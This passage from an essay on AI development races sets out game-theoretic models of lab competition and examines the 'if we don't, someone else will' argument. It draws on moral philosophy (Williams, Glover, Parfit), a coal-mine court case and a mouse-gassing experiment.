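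If one rule bound all three labs, they would accept another month of delay as long as it reduced the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would require a reduction of at least 8.3 points. Of those 8.3 points, 0.25 reflects ordinary impatience for profit, and 0.5 comes from an externality, since each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. The remaining 7.5 comes from the race itself, because a month's lead improves a lab's chance of taking the commercial prize from the other two. The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance is 6%.

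Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then calculated how strong the competition must be for labs to race that fast. His results therefore show how large the effect of competition could be, but they are not evidence that the true risk is near 75%. The comparisons between cases are more informative. The chance of catastrophe falls to 53% with two labs instead of three, and rises to 81% with four or five. If arriving early counted half as much toward winning the prize, the risk with three labs would be 49%.

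### When better safety technology leads to more risk

A discovery that makes AI safer can lead companies to take more risks. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors in which a company can have a more capable system if it accepts a higher chance of disaster. Suppose a company is willing to run a 10% risk, and a breakthrough halves the risk of any given system. The company could keep its current design and run a 5% risk, or build a more powerful system that still carries a 10% risk. If its rivals are about to build more powerful systems, it will lose customers unless it does the same, and the public may end up with better products that are no safer.

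Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risks because they are better protected. Cyclists who wear helmets may ride faster, for example, though they usually keep some of the safety benefit. Competition can push companies to take enough extra risk to cancel the whole benefit of a safety improvement. Trager and his colleagues found cases in which a safety breakthrough increases the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers the assumptions behind them restrictive and the result highly unlikely in practice.

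The effect of a safety breakthrough depends on whether companies have room to speed up. If they are already building the most capable systems they can, a breakthrough can only make those systems safer. Companies that have been holding back because of the danger will speed up somewhat once it falls. A small safety discovery may therefore help least at the labs that were most careful. A large enough discovery helps at every lab, because companies eventually reach the limit of what they can build.

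In Gan's model, labs cancel about a quarter of the benefit of better safety research by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But labs would respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. This is a reason to combine safety research with limits on speed, not to do less safety research.

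### Three games that people call a race

Whether a lab should hold back can depend on what its rival does, and three different situations are called a race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, shows how one can turn into another as the danger grows. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a lab, losing −10, and a catastrophe −90. If neither lab races, both get 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. In the tables, the first number in each cell is the lab's expected payoff and the second is its rival's.

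In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. This is the situation if the winning AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds back | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| Lab races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

In a **stag hunt**, holding back is best if the other side does too, but racing is best if it doesn't. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Raising the chance of catastrophe to 20% produces a stag hunt.

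| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds back | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| Lab races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

In the third game, which game theorists call **harmony**, racing harms the racer whatever the other side does. This game can arise if the loser's AI is dangerous too. Suppose each lab that races has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance is 36% if both race.

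| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds back | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| Lab races | −10, −26 | −32, −32 |

The last two tables differ in only one pair of numbers, but that difference reverses what a lab should do when its rival is racing. The lab should race if a second racer adds no danger, and stay out if a second racer adds more.

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from a catastrophe. Here that threshold is 10/100, or 10%. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, although people usually cite fear of losing as the reason they can't stop.

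The threshold depends on whose losses count. In Kovařík's accounting, the most a company can lose is its own existence. If it values a catastrophe at −10 instead of −90, the threshold rises to 50%. At a 20% risk, its employees, who count everyone's lives, would be in a stag hunt and would want a deal with the rival, but the company would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would do better to break the deal.

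Published models disagree partly because they give players different choices. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries is certain to build the technology, and that each chooses only between a normal and an accelerated pace. They find that countries accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived downsides of hurrying. When the downsides are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race between countries to superintelligence and call it a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They argue that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, the race is extremely dangerous, because it raises the risk of war between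 great powers and of losing control of the AI.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives the usual argument that accelerating is better for a company whatever its competitors do. If they hold back, it can capture the market, and if they accelerate, it must keep up or become obsolete. Both claims are true in the first table. In the second, a company that races alone may capture the market, but its expected payoff is −10 because the danger it creates outweighs the prize.

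### Trust, and seeing a rival stop

The heads of two labs have described their preferences in a way that fits a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. Neither man had to act on his answer, so the answers may not show what they would actually do.

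Stag hunts are easier to escape than prisoner's dilemmas because neither side wants to cheat once it is sure the other will cooperate, but it is hard to become sure. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each stop developing for good. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If the firms find out slowly enough, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain.

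Whether firms stop depends on how much they trust each other, as well as on how quickly they can see each other stop. If each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop, they always race until disaster. If the suspicion is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster detection can do harm in this moderate case, because it tempts each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is faster still.

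A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race when risk is low and keep to the pace of safety research when it is high, and at intermediate risk either can happen. These firms care only about their own profits, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they gave any weight to harm to outsiders. Trustworthy staff could therefore make a difference even in a race, provided they had some say in what their company did.

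In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, firms find restraint harder when they can hide their best models for a while before releasing them, because each can build up a lead before the other notices. Armstrong and his colleagues found in 2013 that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their analysis choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to hurry. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, so seeing what a rival does lets them respond to its restraint as well as to its haste. Real labs also choose repeatedly, which makes the newer result more relevant to them.

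### People and language models in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played such a game. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Those who were ahead tended to become more careful, while those who fell behind kept taking risks. Players did not have to enjoy risk for its own sake to behave this way.

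*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier language models in a two-company game of this kind, designed by Domingos and Han. In every round, both companies choose between safe and unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Unsafe development always earns more in that round, but each unsafe choice adds to the risk a company carries through the race. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The models tended towards extreme strategies, whereas people's strategies were more varied.

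In this game, a company bears the risk it takes, so the gamble is more like risking bankruptcy than risking other people's lives. The game can't show whether players would hesitate if the danger fell on the public.

### The case that AI development is not a race

Katja Grace accepts that many people are trying to build AI very fast, but argues on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that this doesn't show that going fast is in their interest. In her example, champions might play chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. If they said they had to risk your family's lives to win the chess championship, you would want to know whether there was one. She also suggests imagining several cities, each hurrying to drag a huge wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do, although nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

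Grace set out the reasoning in TIME in 2023. She argued that, unlike in an ordinary arms race, the winner may be the AI rather than any of the competitors. Whether hurrying makes sense then depends on how much safer a slower pace would be, how much one developer's caution protects everyone, how bad it is to come second, and how others respond. She compares the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One of them decides to sprint, reasoning that Bob might sprint and would be less careful, while Bob may be thinking the same about him.

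In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander objects on historical grounds to treating AI as a race. Edison, Benz and Ford grew rich, but no country gained lasting dominance from electricity or cars, and everyone in the developed world now has both. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. He thinks AI would be like that only if a system at some threshold began improving itself so quickly that a rival six months behind was suddenly centuries behind. But in that case the developers would have no time to check whether each new version still did what they wanted. People who want to race therefore have to assume explosive progress to argue that winning matters, and ordinary progress to argue that they can race safely. Alexander does allow that if somebody had worked out how to align such a system, it would be good for them to build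 it first.

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in the Lawfare article *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the competition between the United States and China has no finish line, and that knowledge about AI leaks to competitors. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has reported that DeepSeek and two other companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. If followers learn this much from the leader, a leader that speeds up also speeds them up. Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips, but these technologies depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy.

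Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against the racer's own interest. They stress that AGI brings several separate dangers. Even if a developer's AI does what it is told, somebody may misuse it, humans may gradually cede control to such systems, or smaller harms may accumulate into a catastrophe. If four independent dangers each had a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be nearly 19%. A winner that took these dangers seriously would have to be careful about how it used its AI, so winning would be worth less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning would bring complete domination over the losers.

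### The case for being first

People who favour racing are mostly thinking of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage" and Amodei of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies. On this view, Alexander's examples, such as electricity, don't apply because those technologies did not improve themselves. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, a small lead can grow instead of disappearing. Alexander doubted this in 2023, but on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic is now relying on its lead growing this way.

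Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, objected in 2025 that the argument combines several claims: that such an AI is possible, that the United States can build it soon enough, that American dominance would be good, and that the effort would be worthwhile even after China reacts to it. Someone could accept the first and reject the rest. A much stronger country also can't always impose its will, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Arbel and Tokson add that self-improving AI would still need chips and electricity, so returns may diminish and rivals may catch up once their own systems start improving themselves. Nobody has yet seen how far self-improvement goes, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

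Others defend speed without assuming that the winner will dominate. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that it could be more stable for AGI to arrive sooner, because governments may dangerously misjudge one another during a long period of uncertainty beforehand. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, who previously led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, warns that rapid development is already causing developers to cut corners.

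*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the most rigorous reply to the critics, accepts that racing may destroy the racer. It analyses a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hits everyone. A developer who expects its rival to go ahead faces the catastrophe either way, so it decides based on the prize alone, and warning it that the technology is dangerous would not slow it down. The paper calls the conditions in which developers deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

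This argument describes the right-hand column of the stag hunt table, where a lab loses 18 by racing and 26 by holding back. It holds only if the rival will go ahead regardless and a second racer adds no danger of its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's separate dangers count against the second condition, because a second lab's system can be stolen or misused even if it arrives late. The paper also finds that developers in such a race always deploy earlier than would be best for society, so the argument explains why a developer might race but doesn't give the public a reason to welcome it.

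Most of this dispute concerns countries, but a company with no hope of ruling the world can still be under pressure, because customers prefer the newest model and investors notice when it falls behind. Beliefs about what the winner would gain affect companies too. Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of a race helps to create one, since each side takes the other's spending as proof that the threat is real. Such talk also gives labs an excuse for neglecting safety.

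## When "if we don't, someone else will" is a sound argument

People sometimes say "if we don't, someone else will" as a lazy excuse, and sometimes after thinking carefully about a rival. Whether the argument is sound depends on who would step in, how likely that is, how careful they would be, and how the speaker's decision would affect everyone else's.

### Three speakers and two versions

An employee, a company and a government can all make the argument, but each means a different "someone else". An engineer means the next applicant for her job, who won't get it if she does. A company means a rival lab, which will usually keep building whether or not the company does, so if the company joins in, the world has two developers instead of one. A government means a foreign state, which it can't command but can negotiate with.

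The philosopher Bernard Williams tells a story about such a decision in *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist argues that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the job will go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

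The older chemist makes two separate claims. The no-difference version of the argument is that refusing changes nothing, because the same work will happen anyway. The worse-hands version is that refusing makes things worse, because someone less careful will do the work.

Somebody who uses the no-difference version needs all of these to be true:

1. Another party would do the same thing.
2. It would do so about as soon and about as dangerously.
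3. Going ahead doesn't make anyone else's work faster or riskier.
4. Taking part in something harmful isn't wrong if the harm would have happened anyway.

The worse-hands version needs different premises:

1. Another party would probably do the same thing.
2. It would be less careful, by enough to outweigh the chance that nobody steps in.
3. By going ahead, the speaker would displace or restrain that party, and not simply join it.
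4. The speaker will still be the more careful one when care becomes expensive.
5. It is permissible to impose a risk on people to spare them a larger one.

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the national version of this argument when he said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Axios reports him saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Taken literally, this means that no danger from American AI, however large, could be a reason to pause. Anyone who thinks an uncontrolled AI might kill Americans and Chinese alike has to reject that.

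Bessent also assumed that China would keep going regardless of what the United States did. Two months later he described plans for the two governments to hold a dialogue on superintelligence, share methods of testing models, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These plans are much less than a joint pause, but if the governments can agree on even this much, China's choices probably depend partly on what the United States does.

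### One project and two possible builders

The argument depends heavily on the replacement probability, the chance that another party would do the same thing if this one held back. As an invented example, suppose that only one developer will ever build a certain dangerous system. The chance of catastrophe is 8% if a careful lab builds it, 12% if a replacement does, and zero if nobody does.

If the replacement probability is 0.6, the risk after the careful lab abstains is 0.6 × 12%, or 7.2%. This is less than the 8% risk if the lab goes ahead, so it should abstain. If the replacement probability is 0.9, abstaining leaves a risk of 10.8%, so the lab should go ahead. The two choices carry equal risk when the replacement probability is two-thirds.

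In general, going ahead lowers the risk only if the ratio of the lab's risk to its replacement's is less than the probability that another lab would replace it. If that probability is 0.9, the lab's risk has to be more than 10% lower than its replacement's, and if it is 0.6, more than 40% lower.

A lab that is no safer than its replacement therefore can't lower the risk by going ahead. At best it leaves the risk unchanged, and only if the replacement is certain. So the no-difference version may answer an objection to going ahead, but it doesn't give a reason for it. George's reason would be his salary, and a company's would usually be profit.

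When the stakes are this high, a lab's decision can matter even if another developer would almost certainly replace it. Suppose the replacement is just as dangerous as the lab and has a 99% chance of stepping in. Abstaining lowers the risk from 12% to 11.88%, which prevents 9.6 million expected deaths when eight billion lives are at stake. The same reasoning can favour going ahead. If the lab were 2% safer than this replacement, building the system itself would prevent the same number of expected deaths.

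The decision to abstain should take into account every possible outcome, not just the most likely one. With a replacement probability of 0.6, someone will probably step in, so abstaining will probably make things worse. It still lowers the overall risk, because nobody builds anything in the other 40% of cases. The philosopher Derek Parfit's *What We Together Do* (1988) makes the general point with an example about trapped miners. Ten men are together in one of two shafts, each equally likely, and the water is rising. Rescuers can close one of three gates. The first saves all ten if they are in one shaft and none if they are in the other, the second does the reverse, and the third saves nine wherever they are. The rescuers should close the third gate, although they know that one of the others would save more.

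### A rival that is already building

A frontier lab can seldom take a rival's place this way. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that a rival is certain to build the system, with a 12% risk of catastrophe, and that only the first system finished is dangerous. If the careful lab joins in, it has a 30% chance of finishing first, with an 8% risk. But the competition makes the rival hurry, raising its risk to 14%.

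If the careful lab joins, the risk is

0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 14% = 12.2%

which is slightly worse than the 12% it would have been if the lab had stayed out. The lab is much safer than its rival and still makes things worse. Its chance of winning takes 1.2 percentage points off the risk, but the rival's haste adds 1.4.

To find the break-even point, let w be the lab's chance of finishing first, a its own risk, b the rival's risk without competition, and d the rise in the rival's risk when the lab joins. Joining lowers the overall risk only if

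wa + (1 − w)(b + d) < b

which simplifies to

d < w(b − a)/(1 − w).

Here the limit is 0.3 × 4/0.7, or about 1.7 points. If joining the race makes the careful lab hurry too, so that its own risk rises as much as its rival's, the limit falls to 1.2 points.

The worse-hands version works better for a lab that is likely to win. With a 0.5 chance of finishing first, the careful lab could raise its rival's risk by up to 4 points before it did more harm than good. With a 0.1 chance, the limit would be less than half a point. But a strong competitor probably alarms its rivals more than a weak one, so a lab that is more likely to win may also raise its rival's risk more. Economists' models of races disagree about how much an extra competitor reduces caution.

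If the system that finishes second is also dangerous, the case for joining is much weaker. If the two systems carry independent risks of 8% and 14%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 21%, compared with 12% if the careful lab stays out.

### Delay, learning and influence

These sums leave out time. If the careful lab abstains, its replacement may need two more years to build the same system, and other people can use those years for safety research. Suppose the replacement probability is 0.9, as before, but the extra research cuts the replacement's risk from 12% to 8.5%. Abstaining then leaves a risk of about 7.7%, so the lab should hold back after all. The delay would also postpone any benefits from the system, such as help in curing diseases, so the lab would have to weigh the lives lost by waiting against the lower risk.

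Labs also learn from one another, as DeepSeek did from OpenAI's o1. A lab that says others would soon build the same thing may be right partly because it has already shown them it's possible. Safety techniques can spread the same way, which counts in favour of a lab that publishes them.

Companies often say that they need to be at the frontier to influence rules and norms. In the example where the rival is certain to go ahead, suppose the careful lab's presence leads the rival to adopt a precaution that lowers its risk by one percentage point, to 13%. The overall risk from joining is then 11.5%, and joining is the better choice. To support the claim about influence, a lab would need to identify precautions that its rivals copied and weigh these against any weakening of the rules by its own lobbying. It would also have to compare its influence as a competitor with the influence it would have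 had by refusing to compete.

The estimates are probably biased, since people at several labs think theirs is the careful one. Suppose each of three labs puts its own risk at 8% and the other two's at 12%, but all three really carry a risk of 11%, and the replacement probability is 0.9. Each lab thinks that going ahead lowers the risk from 10.8% to 8%, when it actually raises the risk from 9.9% to 11%. Outsiders who could inspect all three labs might correct this error, but they could observe only how careful the labs are now. The worse-hands version depends on how careful the winner will be when a rival is about to overtake it.

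### Replaceability in choosing a job

An engineer with an offer from a frontier lab is closer to George's position than the lab is, because another applicant may take her place. Writers on career choice call this replaceability. They measure the difference she makes by comparing her work with what the next applicant would have done. If she would get 10% more done than him, she adds only a tenth of what he would have done.

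This calculation assumes a fixed number of jobs. Frontier labs have grown quickly and compete hard for good researchers, so a lab may want to hire both applicants, in which case all of her work is additional. If there is only one job, the man she displaces will work somewhere else, perhaps at a rival lab. Her full effect includes what he does there and what happens to anyone he displaces in turn.

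A safety-minded engineer who relies on the worse-hands version has to believe that she wouldn't speed up the development of powerful models more than the other applicant would, that she would make the models safer, and that she couldn't do more good elsewhere, such as in government or at an independent testing organisation. The first two beliefs are hard to hold at once, because a talented engineer is likely to be better than her replacement at both speeding up development and making models safer, and the two kinds of work often overlap.

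Taking the job can have other benefits. An employee can warn the public if her lab does something reckless, and her colleagues may take the danger more seriously if they talk with someone who is worried about it. But a lab is likely to share its most sensitive plans only with senior staff, so a new recruit may never see what she would need to report. If she does report something, she probably won't be able to do so again.

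The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, discusses a scientist in much the same position as George. Glover thinks most of the reasons to refuse are side effects of the decision. He points out that the scientist could look for more useful research, whereas the other applicants probably don't choose their work for its usefulness. Refusing on principle might also make weapons research a little less respectable among the scientist's colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.

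Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job to do it badly, working slowly but not slowly enough to be fired. He would have to lie constantly, and Glover doubts that people can confine such dishonesty to one part of their lives. The scientist might also come to despise himself, even if he still believed he was doing the right thing, and Glover thinks people generally need some self-respect to behave morally at all.

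These side effects don't always favour refusing. Glover imagines a scientist whom nobody listens to, who has a large family to support and hardly any chance of other work, and accepts that the balance might then favour taking the job. Williams is more sceptical about side effects in general. He thinks George's decision is too private to set a precedent and other people's minds are probably made up already.

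A refusal can have more influence if it starts what Glover calls a spiral. When some people sell a currency, for example, others lose confidence in it and sell too. Similarly, one resignation can make the next one easier. But nobody knows in advance how many resignations it takes to start a spiral. The colleagues who publicly backed Coxon stayed in their jobs.

### Whether George should refuse

Williams thinks George should turn the job down even if the older chemist is right about the facts. He is arguing against utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most happiness overall. If only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Williams calls this negative responsibility. It would make George as responsible for the work of his zealous contemporary as for his own.

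Williams argues that this gives other people's plans too much control over George's. George may have built much of his life around opposing such weapons, and Williams finds it absurd to expect him to drop that commitment because a stranger happens to be keen on weapons research. Williams calls this expectation an attack on George's integrity, because it separates what George does from what he believes.

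Williams thinks other considerations can outweigh integrity. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners. Their captain offers to release nineteen if Jim, a botanist who has arrived by chance, will shoot one himself. Williams thinks Jim should probably accept. The prisoners are standing in front of him, and he knows what will happen if he refuses. More lives may depend on an AI researcher's choice than on Jim's, but like George, she can only guess what would happen if she refused.

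That uncertainty matters. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams accepts that the more horrible an act is, the surer people must be that it will achieve its purpose. But he has no patience with opponents of utilitarianism who simply deny that such choices ever arise. It may be possible that no replacement will step in, but that alone doesn't make a replacement unlikely.

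Glover suspects that people who refuse as George does are keeping their own consciences clear while someone else suffers for it. He quotes Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's principle that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover contrasts this with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An old woman is burning in a lake of fire, and an angel tries to pull her out with an onion, because she once gave an onion to a beggar. Other sinners hold on to her to escape too. She kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

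He does distinguish between two ways Jim might explain a refusal. If Jim said that he couldn't bring himself to shoot anyone, he would be showing an admirable trait that had too much power over him. If he said that he had read Williams and must keep his integrity even though nineteen people he could have saved would die, he would be behaving like the old woman.

Williams replies that the charge of self-indulgence applies only to people who act for the sake of their self-image. A man may act recklessly because he loves Isolde, or because he likes to see himself as a great Tristan. Similarly, George may refuse because he hates these weapons or because he enjoys being the kind of person who refuses, and only the second motive is self-indulgent. Williams adds that utilitarians can be self-indulgent too, if they care more about their image as benefactors than about the people they are supposed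 to help. A researcher would therefore be self-indulgent if she resigned to feel pure, or if she stayed because she likes being the responsible person in the room.

Integrity seems a much better reason for a person to refuse than for a company. A lab has no convictions beyond those of the people who run it, and they are deciding for thousands of others. If the facts supported the argument that the work would otherwise fall into worse hands, the directors could be right to go ahead and one of their engineers could also be right to refuse. The directors would still have to check the facts, and the lab would have to slow down if its engineers kept refusing.

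Williams treats public officials separately, because citizens expect a minister to get results and moral expectations govern relations between states less than they govern ordinary life. Glover adds that a country that disarmed without considering how others would respond might be destroyed. Bessent therefore has a stronger reason than George to consider what a rival will do. His responsibility to the public also gives him a stronger reason to find out whether China would refuse to stop.

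### Harms that people cause only together

Suppose five labs each say that the other four will build a dangerous system anyway. Each is right about what would happen if it alone stopped, but the five could prevent the system from being built by stopping together. Another lab is so likely to replace one that stops partly because every lab accepts the argument that someone else will build the system.

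A similar problem arises when each person's contribution is too small to notice. In an example of Glover's, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals a villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so they tie up the villagers, who have a hundred beans each, and every bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim that he has harmed nobody, although the villagers are as hungry as they were the first week. The New Statesman describes a similar case by Parfit, in which torturers turn a switch many times and no single turn makes a noticeable difference to the victim's pain.

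Glover's solution is to count each act as a fraction of the total harm. This works for harms that come in degrees, such as hunger, but not where there is a sharp threshold, as in an election that a candidate wins by a thousand votes. When an engineer brings a dangerous model forward by a few hours, the harm is more a matter of degree than of a threshold, because every hour of delay gives others a little more time to make the model safe. But she shouldn't simply divide the total danger by the number of engineers. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, also treats that as an error, and recommends asking what difference the act makes compared with the alternatives.

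Parfit also considered acts that make no difference by themselves. He imagined two men who shoot him at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each could truthfully say that Parfit would have died anyway. In 1984 he concluded that such an act can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. On this view, the five labs might all be acting wrongly even though each is right that the other four would go ahead without it.

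Four years later Parfit withdrew this claim, writing that "the mistake was mine". In his new view, each person should do whatever has the best expected result, given the evidence about what others will do. In one of his cases, two people each choose between A and B. The outcome is best if both choose B, second-best if both choose A, and bad if they choose differently, much as in a stag hunt. Someone with good reason to expect the other to choose A should choose A too. If both do so, each has acted rightly, although together they could have done better. Parfit sees no contradiction in this, since neither person can bring about the best outcome alone, but the two can together.

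He expects two well-meaning people who understand each other's aims to choose B, because the best outcome stands out. They might fail if a "credible joker" had told each of them that the other would choose A, and he would blame the joker for that. Two labs whose leaders would both prefer to stop could be in the same position if each keeps hearing from people it trusts that the other will never stop.

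Other philosophers defend a view closer to Parfit's earlier one, that people can be complicit in a harm, sharing responsibility for it by taking part, whether or not they made a difference. A getaway driver can't excuse himself by saying that the gang had another driver ready. But Björn Petersson points out that if taking part is separate from making a difference, something else has to determine who took part. It might be how a person's act relates to the others' acts, or some causal role they all share. A lab whose own model causes a disaster clearly took part in it. It is harder to say whether a lab took part if its careful work put pressure on a reckless rival, and harder still to say whether someone in that lab's billing department did.

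Complicity counts against the no-difference version, as the getaway driver example shows, but it is less decisive against the worse-hands version. If the driver agreed to drive because the gang's other driver was likely to run over pedestrians, he would still be helping with a robbery, but he would have a much better excuse.

### Coal mines and market substitution

Mining companies have made the replacement argument in court for years. They call it market substitution and argue that if a court blocks one mine, another will supply the same coal. Critics call it the drug dealer's defence. The best-known rejection of the argument is *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), in which Brian Preston, chief judge of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, refused permission for an open-cut coal mine at Rocky Hill in Australia. The company had planned to extract 21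 million tonnes over 16 years.

The company's climate expert told the court that steelmakers had few alternatives to this kind of coal. If Australia didn't supply it, he said, investment would move to mines in countries such as India and Indonesia, and emissions would be at least as high. Preston disagreed. In extracts from the judgment published in an environmental law site's *Gloucester Resources case*, he wrote that other countries might follow Australia's lead and refuse new mines. He added that whether other coal would replace Rocky Hill's depended on prices, supply and demand, and that the court could not assume it would without evidence about these.

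Preston cited a 2017 decision in which a US appeals court called a similar assumption "irrational" because it contradicted basic economics. If a mine doesn't open, the price of coal rises slightly. Other mines then produce more, but buyers also use less, so the other mines replace only part of the missing coal. Suppose a 1% rise in price makes other mines increase their output by s% and makes buyers cut their use by d%. The share of the missing coal that other mines replace is then roughly s/(s + d). With invented figures of 2 for s and 0.5 for d, they replace 80% and the remaining 20% stays in the ground. Steelmakers' lack of alternatives would make d small, so the company's expert had a point, but other mines would replace all the missing coal only in extreme cases.

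The same formula applies to engineers. If an engineer turns down a job at a lab, the lab may have to offer slightly higher pay, which attracts some people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere but also leads labs to hire slightly fewer people overall.

Preston also objected on principle, writing that an unacceptable harm doesn't become acceptable because some hypothetical alternative might cause the same harm. This is close to the complicity view, and it suits someone whose job is to approve or refuse projects. A judge who accepted the market substitution argument without evidence would have to accept it from every applicant, since each could point to all the others.

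The judgment has limited weight as a precedent. Preston's main reasons for refusing the mine were its effects on the landscape and on the people living nearby, and he treated climate change as a further reason. Walker (2019), in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning [2019] NSWLEC 7*, a barrister's note on the case, points out that he was deciding whether the mine should go ahead, not reviewing whether another official had acted lawfully. Australian courts and the federal government had accepted versions of market substitution in a series of cases since 2005. But in September 2019 the state's Independent Planning Commission rejected the argument again when it refused another large mine, at Bylong.

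The replacement argument is stronger for coal mines than for AI labs. A new mine lowers the price of coal, which discourages other mines at least a little, whereas a new AI competitor may make the others work faster. Economists can also use decades of prices to estimate how mines and buyers respond, but there are no comparable records of how labs respond when one of them holds back. To meet Preston's standard, a lab would have to produce evidence about particular rivals, including what they were building, how soon they could finish it without the lab's example to follow, and what precautions they would take.

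## What experiments show about groups, markets and the replacement argument

Most people who use the replacement argument never have to prove that somebody else would do the same thing, though a court can demand evidence of it. Economists have tested how the argument affects behaviour by offering people money to do something harmful and varying whether others could do the same harm.

### Eight people and eight mice

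In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people in Bonn, mainly undergraduates, €10 each to have a mouse gassed. Anyone who turned down the money could save a mouse. Participants first watched a video of mice being gassed. The mice in the experiment were healthy but unsuitable for research, and their laboratory would have killed them anyway, though participants learned this only afterwards.

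In one condition, 124 people decided alone about one mouse each, and 46.0% took the money. In the other, 128 people decided in groups of eight, at the same time and without seeing one another's choices. Everyone who chose killing received €10, but a single such choice killed all eight of the group's mice. A person's refusal was therefore pivotal, meaning that it changed the outcome, only if the other seven refused too. In the groups, 58.6% took the money, and every mouse in all 16 groups died.

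Participants' beliefs about the others largely explain who took the money. Suppose someone values €10 at 1 and the death of eight mice at −c, and thinks she has a probability p of being pivotal. If she takes the money, she gets 1 − c. If she refuses, the mice still die with probability 1 − p, so she gets −(1 − p)c on average. Taking the money is therefore better for her when c is less than 1/p. With a 10% chance of being pivotal, she will take it unless the mice matter to her more than ten times as much as the €10. People who thought they were more likely to be pivotal did choose killing less often. But 17.9% of those who were certain that refusing would change nothing refused anyway, as Williams thought George should.

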